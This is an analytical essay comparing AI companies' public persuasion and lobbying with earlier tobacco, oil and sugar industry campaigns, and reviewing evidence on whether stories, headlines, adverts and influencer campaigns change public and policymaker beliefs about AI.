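The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer dispute the common view that the sugar industry paid to shape a generation of dietary advice, in an article that CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises. The Harvard group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry heard about the study only afterwards, and then offered money for a review. The American Heart Association had already told people to eat less saturated fat, and journals did not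 then require authors to disclose their funding.

In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) reply that the reviewers applied a double standard by treating evidence against sugar more harshly than evidence against fat. They add that their papers never concluded that the review meaningfully shaped policy. In a response printed beside the letter, Johns and Oppenheimer point to interviews in which members of the team said the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades", and argue that researchers are also responsible for what they tell journalists.

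Nobody has shown that the Harvard scientists would have written a different review without the money. They were willing to disappoint the dairy industry, which suggests that they meant what they wrote. This does not clear the sponsor, because a company does not need to bribe a scientist if it can find one who already agrees and pay to make that view more prominent.

The evidence that the foundation withheld research is better. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* describes Project 259, a rat study the foundation funded in Birmingham, England, from 1967 to 1971. Early results suggested that gut bacteria help sugar raise blood fats, and that sugar might be associated with higher levels of an enzyme that other scientists had linked to bladder cancer. The foundation knew of these results but ended the project and published nothing, so other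 scientists did not learn of them. The findings were preliminary and came from rats, so they would not have proved that sugar harms people.

Anonymous sources have alleged something similar about OpenAI's economic research. Those allegations rest on what people told reporters, whereas historians can read the sugar foundation's own assessment of Project 259.

### Cheerful films about oil and atoms

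Some earlier campaigns were closer to Google's films than to the Frank Statement. In 1956 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, sponsored the cartoon *Destination Earth*. In it, a Martian dictator sends out an explorer, who discovers that Americans owe their comforts to oil and to competition between companies. When the explorer returns with the news, the Martians overthrow the dictator and start drilling for oil.

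Disney's *Our Friend the Atom*, broadcast in 1957, is subtler. The US Navy and General Dynamics, which had built the first nuclear submarine, supported it. In the film, the physicist Heinz Haber tells of a fisherman who lets a genie out of a bottle. The genie threatens to kill him, so the fisherman tricks it back inside and bargains for three wishes. Haber's three wishes for the atom are energy, food and health, and peace.

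The film shows the atom's danger through a genie who begins by promising murder, but presents that danger as something a clever person has already mastered. It spends little time on radioactive waste or reactor accidents. *The Gifted*, the XPRIZE winner, goes further, because the boy's creation turns out to be kind without anyone having to outwit it.

Neither film is evidence of deceit. Nobody has produced a memo in which General Dynamics admitted that the favorable picture of atomic energy was false. Both films are selective, as are the sponsors of hopeful AI stories, and a viewer in the 1950s could have enjoyed them and still opposed a reactor nearby. Calling Google's shorts "tobacco tactics" implies that the company knows of a harm and is using the films to deny it, which is a much more serious charge than one-sidedness.

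### The standard of proof

Historians could prove that tobacco and oil companies deceived the public because they had evidence of what people inside the companies believed and could compare it with what the companies later said publicly. Hiding their sponsorship helped the companies deceive people but was not essential.

| | What people inside knew | What the public heard | Could the public see the sponsor? | How the evidence came out |
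|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Company scientists linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s | There was no proof | Yes in the 1954 advert, no in films | Mostly lawsuits |
| Oil | Warming was likely, with large uncertainties | The uncertainties | Yes, though the adverts looked like editorials | Journalists, archives and the company |
| Sugar | Unpublished results hinted at harm | A review that pointed to fat | No | Archives |
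| AI | Some staff and private reports are more worried than the public wording | Warnings and reassurance together | Often, but not with many influencers | Leaks, evaluators and the companies |

The best-documented case of an AI company's public statements differing from its private ones is probably Anthropic's August account of how much AI had sped up its research. Like Mobil's advertorials, the account gave readers only one side of a mixed private view. But METR published the other side within months, while Mobil's 1983 report took decades to become public.

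Google's treatment of its own AI research is closer to how the tobacco companies handled research. Jones and Sunderland cite a Reuters investigation which found that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, involving its legal, policy and public relations teams. Reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid showing Google's technology in a bad light. A manager told the researchers behind one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". This is documented interference in the wording of research, but it concerned subjects such as bias and content recommendation, and nobody has shown that the reviewers hid evidence of a catastrophic danger.

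Some AI campaigns seem to have hidden their sponsorship more than the oil companies did. Mobil put its name on its advertorials, but most of the influencers in the Urban Legend campaigns gave no sign that anyone had paid them, and the clients are still unknown. Those payments are more like a tobacco company paying to have its cigarettes appear in a Bond film. Unlike in the tobacco case, though, investigators cannot compare the clients' private beliefs with their public message until they know who the clients are.

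### Money for university research

Research on the comparison with tobacco has focused most on universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how tobacco companies and large technology companies fund academics. It describes four uses for the money: making the company look socially responsible, influencing events and decisions at universities, steering the questions scientists ask, and finding receptive academics the company can promote. The sugar foundation's payment to Harvard is a good example of the last.

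The figures that people usually quote come from an earlier version of the same study. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, reports that at a handful of prestigious universities, 88 percent of academics working on AI and 97 percent of those working on its ethics had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one. This measure counts a professor who had one small grant ten years ago the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on a company. The universities were also among those that companies most want to fund, so the figures cannot represent universities in general.

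Later research has measured industry's growing share of large AI models and new researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went to industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Hiscott reports a 2024 finding that papers written entirely by industry researchers were about 73 percent more likely to be highly cited than purely academic ones. The difference may reflect better resources or more interesting results as well as influence.

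AI companies can limit independent research in a way that tobacco companies could not. A university scientist in 1954 could buy cigarettes in a shop and test the smoke on mice without asking Philip Morris, but a scientist who wants to study an unreleased AI model needs the company's permission, and often its computers. The company can limit such research simply by not granting access, which leaves no incriminating record such as a grant or an edited draft.

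The timing of funding can also look suspicious. Jones and Sunderland cite an analysis by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of the industry, which found that Google's grants to European news organisations rose from 22 at the start of 2015 to 276 in 2016, while the European Union was pursuing the company over competition and copyright. The grants fell after the disputes ended. Google may have been trying to win favour with the press, or it may have launched a programme that took a year to get going. Tobacco historians were similarly unsure about the research committee until they could read the minutes of its sponsors' meetings.

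### Where the comparison breaks down

Several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned, while raising money, that AI might kill everyone. Tobacco executives gave no comparable warning about cigarettes. Hiscott, who is otherwise sympathetic to the tobacco analogy, treats this difference as one of its limits, though she allows that the warnings may be self-serving. Even if they are, the AI companies are not doing what the tobacco companies did, because a regulator who believes the warnings is aware of the hazard.

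Talk of risk can also be evasive. Supran and Oreskes found that after 2004, ExxonMobil's advertorials began to accept the reality of climate change, but almost always by implication, through talk of efficiency and new technology. The word "risk" appeared in 13 of the 15 that took this position, and none of them stated outright that humans were warming the planet. Readers learned that the company was addressing a risk, but not what the risk was or who was causing it. An AI company that promises to "manage the risks of advanced AI" may be evasive in the same way, unlike one that says its next model might help a stranger make a biological weapon.

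AI also differs from tobacco in that the worst harms people fear from it have not happened. By 1953 doctors could count patients with lung cancer and ask how many of them smoked, but AI has no such cases to count. Oil is the better comparison here, because Exxon's scientists were also forecasting a harm that nobody could yet detect. But forecasts of warming differed less than forecasts of AI risk do. In the early 1980s Exxon expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause 1.3 to 3.1 degrees of warming, and leading research institutions expected 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. Groups of experts on AI differ roughly tenfold over the chance of an existential catastrophe.

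This disagreement makes it hard to apply Supran and Oreskes's method to AI. They could call a doubt unreasonable because scientists had settled the question by a certain year. Scientists have not settled whether AI could escape human control, so an equivalent rule would count nearly every public denial as reasonable doubt, even when the denial served the speaker's interests. The method would work better on narrower claims, such as whether a filter was running or whether a model had passed a test, because a company can know the answers and misreport them.

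Companies can use the lack of settled science to argue for delay. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The same criticism could be made of AI companies that say the science of testing is too young to support legislation. Taken literally, though, Green's remark would justify almost any restriction on almost any product, and Green knew that his own industry already had a good deal of proof.

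Finally, very few internal documents from AI companies are public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public, but they mostly concern who would control and fund the organisation. The suit that Public Citizen and others filed in November could produce more if it reaches the stage where the parties exchange documents. Documents may also surface by chance. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute* explains that its lead author found 319 sugar industry documents in 2010 by searching Google for the name of a trade group and the word "archives". They were among the papers of a retired chemist who had advised the industry.

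Internal company documents usually become public late. The first research based on internal tobacco documents appeared 41 years after the Frank Statement. Journalists published Exxon's papers 33 years after the 1982 briefing, and the Harvard correspondence took 49 years to emerge. ChatGPT is four years old, so the absence of a damning memo is weak evidence that AI companies have nothing to hide, and no evidence that they do. If such a memo exists, it is probably a dated test result showing that a model could do something its maker was telling customers it could not. It is unlikely to be a general admission that AI is dangerous, since several chief executives have already said that in public.

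## Do these messages change what the public believes?

A campaign can mislead people about who is behind it and still persuade nobody. The most reliable way to test whether a message persuades is to show it to a randomly chosen group, show another group nothing, and then ask both the same questions. Random selection should make the groups otherwise alike. Psychologists have run many such experiments on stories, but far fewer on messages about AI.

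### How stories persuade

Weak points are harder to look for in a story than in an argument, because the audience is busy picturing the scene and wondering what will happen next, which leaves less attention for objections. The plot also usually implies its message without stating it, so there is no sentence to disagree with. A viewer of *The Gifted*, the XPRIZE winner, who hopes that the boy will get some part of his mother back is unlikely to ask who could switch off the system he has built.

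The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "transportation". For *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), they gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl at a shopping mall, and asked them to circle anything that rang false. Readers who were more absorbed circled less and held more beliefs that matched the story. Whether the story was presented as fact or fiction made little difference. However, Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, and people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily.

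A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, gives a better idea of the effect's size. In *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016), Kurt Braddock and James Dillard compared people who received a story with people who did not. The average correlation between receiving a story and holding the belief it promoted was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For attitudes, it was 0.19. If 50 in every 100 people who did not receive a story agreed with its claim, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that roughly 63 in every 100 who did receive it agreed.

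That comparison favors stories, because almost any message may do better than none. In *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (2015), Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li instead compared health stories with health messages that were not stories. The correlation between using a story and persuasion was only 0.063, which would raise the number of people persuaded from 50 in every 100 to about 55. Both averages rely heavily on answers that people gave soon after the message, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the true effects may be smaller.

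### Fiction about machines

Many experts assume that popular fiction misleads people about AI. Participants in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that such stories polarise opinion and distract the public from what the technology can currently do. They may be right, but they had not measured these effects.

In *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel found that people who read a science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot thought it less eerie than people who had read a factual leaflet or nothing. A sponsor of films about friendly AI might hope for this sort of effect. But feeling comfortable with a robot in the same room is very different from believing that companies can control a superintelligent system.

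Frightening films may make people more opposed to autonomous weapons. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to these weapons. However, people who already distrusted such weapons may have enjoyed the films more.

The effect of a film can also wear off. Rachel Howell surveyed British audiences of *The Age of Stupid*, a climate change film, and reported in *Lights, Camera... Action?* (2011) that viewers were more concerned and more motivated to act just after seeing it, but that these effects had gone 10 to 14 weeks later. If *Sweetwater*, Google's film about a holographic mother, works in the same way, a festival audience might leave feeling warmer towards AI but lose that feeling within months. Few people have seen the film, so it could hardly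 have moved national opinion even if it changed every viewer's mind.

### Headlines about extinction

The best experiments on messages about AI concern warnings of catastrophe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

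Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across topics. Across the three experiments, participants rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

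The warnings made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in June, it rose by 0.31, but this result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. They had registered 69 predictions in advance, and at the usual significance threshold, three or four would appear to be confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

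Warnings about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In February, they made people more likely to think that AI could cause immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed the stricter standard. The larger June experiment found a slight difference in the other direction, and its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

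This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not make people less worried about other dangers. It is much weaker evidence about politics, because someone answering a survey can rate every danger highly, while a committee may have time for only one AI bill. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey that showed the headlines, so their results do not show how much of the effect remained a month later.

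Even a lasting rise in concern might not lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for stronger AI governance. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a headline can raise someone's estimate of a remote danger without giving them a reason to call a legislator.

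### An evening at Harvard

A live event may change minds more than a headline does. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then joined him for a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

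The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Someone whose estimate went from 59 to 61 percent would appear to have moved from 50 to 70. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

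People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it gave a higher risk estimate after an hour, and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates.

The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. About half the audience did not complete both surveys, and anyone who disliked the talk could have left without answering. Some of those who completed both may have felt that a higher number was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-authored the study.

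The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned half of the people who signed up to hear the talk a week later, and surveyed everyone at the same times. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments and how much from thinking about extinction for an hour. The study does suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts. If so, a reassuring message could also work best on people who have thought little about AI, and they make up a large part of a television advert's audience.

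### Would a favourable advert work?

None of these experiments used a film, advert or influencer post that an AI company had paid for. The headlines about AI's benefits came closest, but Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on the effects of the warnings. AI companies can test their adverts on viewers before broadcasting them, but have little reason to publish the results.

Research on election adverts gives a rough idea of what to expect. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reports 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans, using 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, seeing an advert changed the share of people who intended to vote for a candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

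An advert about AI might do better, because most Americans had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016 and fewer have firm opinions about the control of advanced AI. It might also do worse, because companies are asking people to trust an industry they already distrust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

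### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

More Americans view AI negatively than positively in all five polls that Roser (2026) compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers people can choose. When Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52 percent did, and 39 percent said it does more harm. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, leaving 11 percent for any other answer.

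Comparing answers to the same question is a safer way to measure changes over time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question since 2021, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys four months apart. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

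| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What it asked | Result | Previous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited, more concerned or equally both | 52% more concerned | 50% in June 2025 |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | 39% more harm | 31% in 2025 |
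| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years will be positive, negative or equal | 39% negative | 42% in February–March 2026 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | Whether AI in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly | None given |

A journalist could use these polls to report that concern about AI is rising sharply, holding steady or even falling slightly. The closest earlier comparison for the AP-NORC question is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which puts the share at 63 percent in February. The two results are nearly the same, but Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, so comparing them is a poor way to measure change.

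Pew's longer series shows that most of the increase in concern had happened by mid-2023. The share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It then jumped to 52 percent by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that figure. The jump came after the release of ChatGPT and well before Google's films, the AI super PACs or OpenAI's purchase of a talk show, so none of those could have caused or prevented it. The open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and may have contributed, but so may people's first use of a chatbot.

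The average has held steady since then, while age groups have moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent. A campaign that reassured older television viewers while annoying younger people online would leave the national figure unchanged, although nothing in the polls suggests that a campaign caused either change.

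Few of these questions concern advanced AI risk directly, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if the risk can be small, since the question asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival and 35 of the 73 percentage points came from people who were only somewhat concerned. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm, which fits the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

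Using AI may affect opinions more than hearing about it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. The gap remained after controlling for party, age, income and several other factors. Either trying AI reassures people, or people who dislike it avoid it. If trying it reassures them, a free chatbot may be better publicity than a film. But frequent users were about as likely as non-users to oppose a data centre in their area.

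### The backlash against paid creators

Some of the industry's publicity has annoyed its audience. In early August 2026, OpenAI took a group of online creators to a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley to try ChatGPT Work, its new office tools. The programme included beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. In *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*, Sataua (2026) quotes a joke that the company was sending its guests to see nature before turning it into a data centre. OpenAI said such trips were standard practice in the technology industry.

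The backlash seems to have surprised the creators. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* describes one who deleted her post after hostile replies. Another, the workplace adviser Grace McCarrick, kept hers up and wrote that she "genuinely had no idea that people were this anti-AI". Many of the critics were angry about data centres. One said she had spent June campaigning unpaid for data-centre rules and considered it immoral for other creators to accept the trip.

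How most people reacted is less clear. Huxiu's *AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026), a Chinese business article on the rising price of influencers' praise for AI, reports that McCarrick's video had fewer than 300 likes early in the dispute and another guest's had under 15,000 views. Two videos attacking the trip had more than 500,000 views combined. However, Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash* cites an analysis by the media monitoring firm CARMA that rated 59 percent of online conversations about the trip as positive and 26.1 percent as negative.

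Both could be accurate. If CARMA weighted every post equally, a cheerful post that ten people saw would count as much as an angry one that 250,000 people saw. View counts can also mislead, because many people who watched the critical videos may have disagreed with them. People who comment on either side are also unlikely to be typical of viewers.

The anger spread beyond OpenAI's guests. Huxiu reports that followers attacked creators who promoted Anthropic's Claude and Dreamina, an AI design tool from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The science presenter Hank Green, who had not taken money from an AI company, apologised after followers complained about how much he used ChatGPT for research. One talent agent said he might charge large AI companies 20 to 30 percent more than a creator's usual fee. This suggests he sees a risk to the creator's reputation, though agents may also charge rich clients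 more because they can pay.

The same article describes another case with a much larger audience. In late August a creator posted 13 Instagram videos about a feud between nursery-school parents over Oreo biscuits, using Suno, an AI music tool, to turn the parents' messages into songs. The first video passed 10 million views. Viewers then discovered that the creator was a paid partner of Suno, which confirmed the partnership but denied any part in the plot. OpenAI's guests, by contrast, named their sponsor and were criticised for it. The two campaigns differed in so many other ways that only an experiment on sponsorship labels could show whether disclosure explains the different responses.

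### The missing comparison

A campaign can be unpopular and still succeed. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) concludes that the AI industry's election spending is backfiring. It relies on a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group in an alliance that opposes such spending. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they learned the candidate had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. But most voters never learn this, so the survey measured how people think they would react to information that the campaigns don't give them.

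Measuring a campaign's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The Annenberg surveys found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent between late winter and summer 2026, soon after Meta's campaign about farming towns. This national rise is compatible with the campaign having either reduced or increased opposition. If, to take an invented example, opposition rose by 12 points in cities without Meta's adverts and by 8 points in otherwise similar cities with them, the adverts would have prevented a third of the increase. If it rose by 15 points in the cities with the adverts, they would probably have backfired.

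The same problem affects claims of success. If concern had fallen in 2026, the industry's publicists might have taken credit for a change caused by better products or a year with few accidents.

National polls would also miss a modestly successful campaign. Suppose a campaign reaches 30 percent of adults and lowers the share of them who are concerned about AI from 52 to 50 percent. If concern among the other 70 percent does not change, the national figure falls by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 percentage points. That is about 1.6 million American adults, which could matter in a close election. But a typical poll has a margin of error of about three points, so it cannot detect the change.

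Comparing polls from before and after the campaign makes the problem worse, because both have sampling error. If each poll surveys about 1,000 people, each has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin on the difference between them is about 4.2 points (3 multiplied by the square root of 2). Reducing that margin to 0.6 points would require about 53,000 people in each poll.

An experiment needs far fewer participants because it does not dilute the effect with people who never saw the campaign. If researchers chose at random who saw it, they would be looking for the full two-point effect, and about 4,800 people in each group would bring the margin of error down to two points. They would still miss a real effect of that size about half the time, so a careful researcher would want larger groups.

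In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points in four months, but the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. That range is wide enough to fit an effect 12 times as large as the one in the invented campaign, or a campaign that made people more worried. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, the range is narrower but still runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3.

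### Years of repetition

The evidence is therefore strongest for the immediate effects of stories and headlines, and weakest for what the industry's campaigns have done to public opinion.

| Possible effect | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stories change beliefs soon after people receive them | Measured | Many experiments, few of them about AI |
| Warnings of extinction raise concern about it without consistently lowering concern about present harms | Measured, in the short term | Three large experiments |
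| Public events persuade newcomers more than experts | Inferred | One self-selected audience with no control group |
| Industry-funded stories and adverts reassure people about AI | Inferred | Research on other stories and on election adverts |
| Promoting AI damages creators' reputations | Inferred | Comments, apologies and one agent's prices |
| Industry campaigns have changed national opinion about AI risk | Unknown | Polls cannot isolate their effect |
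| Years of similar messages change beliefs about AI | Unknown | Research on other subjects points both ways |

Long-term effects are particularly hard to judge because research on other subjects suggests they could be larger or smaller than a single experiment would show. The effect of *The Age of Stupid* faded within months, but fiction can also become more persuasive with time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave people a story containing false statements about the real world. The story influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading, perhaps because they remembered the statements but forgot where they had read them.

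Repetition can make a claim more believable even without a story. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements three times, two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in statements they had seen before, whether true or false. A person who hears every week that America must beat China in AI may come to believe it in the same way, without remembering any particular advert.

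Studies of television suggest that many years of exposure have a real but small effect on what viewers believe. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan's *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (1997) combined studies of whether heavy viewers come to see the world as television shows it, and found an average correlation of about 0.09. Part of that correlation may arise because people choose programmes that match what they already believe.

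Such research will be hard to repeat for AI because, after a few years, almost everyone will have seen the messages. A company could still measure how its own adverts affect beliefs by withholding them from randomly chosen cities for a year and polling people there and elsewhere. Advertisers already use this method to measure how adverts affect sales.

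## Do these messages change what policymakers believe?

To change a law, a company has to persuade far fewer people than it would to change public opinion. A few hundred legislators, regulators and advisers may decide what an AI law contains, and lobbyists can meet many of them in person. Policymakers are harder to study than the public because much of the persuasion happens in private and busy officials rarely take part in experiments.

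### Belief and political cost

Suppose a senator who once supported compulsory safety tests for AI votes against them. She may now believe the tests would hold back useful research, or she may still think they are wise but fear that a super PAC will pay for adverts against her. Her vote is the same either way, but if she acted from fear, she would probably still support the tests in an anonymous survey, and she might vote for them once the threat had gone.

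Some pressure is plainly about the electoral risk of supporting AI regulation. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would give money to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Officials could draw that conclusion from the announcement, or from the super PACs' later spending, without changing their minds about AI.

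Such pressure can also come from within a party. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*, the White House sent Republican lawmakers in Utah a one-sentence memo opposing a bill that would have made leading AI companies publish their safety plans. The White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda. One sentence is too short to persuade anyone that the bill was bad, but Republicans could see from it that voting for the bill would put them at odds with their president.

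The side with money and White House support does not always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that 17 Republican governors had opposed the provision. The vote is weak evidence of what the 99 senators believed, since senators gain little by defending a provision that is about to fail. But it is consistent with research described in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, which found that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians when choosing issues to take up.

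### How a frame reaches an official

In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues gave experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

| Channel | What a company does | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Holds meetings, dinners and briefings, often through lobbyists | 13 |
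| Academic capture | Funds researchers or promotes those who already agree | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds some facts and publicises others | 9 |
| Status | Relies on the prestige of its engineers and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Pays for articles or events, or benefits from close ties with journalists | 7 |

These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The interviews also took place in early 2024, before the AI super PACs existed, which may explain why only four experts named donations and gifts.

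Industry's access to policymakers is its easiest advantage to measure. In 2023, industry employed 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington. In Brussels, it accounted for 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered. One interviewee said elected officials feel they have to see lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else present. Companies can use that knowledge to win arguments about how to measure a risk before anyone has discussed who should bear it.

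Companies' own policies can also become models for laws. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to produce similar documents. If Anthropic's example influenced the law, it helped create a new legal duty, so agenda-setting need not lead to regulatory capture. The example may still have drawn attention away from stricter ideas, such as licences.

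Expert advice often reaches legislators through hearings. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. She looked for assumptions about AI that speakers shared, focusing on those based on older ideas of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. This approach can reveal assumptions that nobody at the hearings questioned, but it is less suited to measuring how often the industry's view prevailed, because she was looking for that view.

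People who move between government and industry bring ideas as well as contacts. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

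Companies have also helped pay for technical experts in congressional offices. The former staffer said that offices with such expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. The funding may have swayed the experts in the companies' favor, or the experts may understand the technology well enough to see which rules would not work. Comparing these offices with others whose experts had independent funding would help distinguish these explanations.

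### Evidence in public comments

American agencies usually have to invite and consider written comments when they plan a new rule. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for "information capture", submitting so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited mostly websites.

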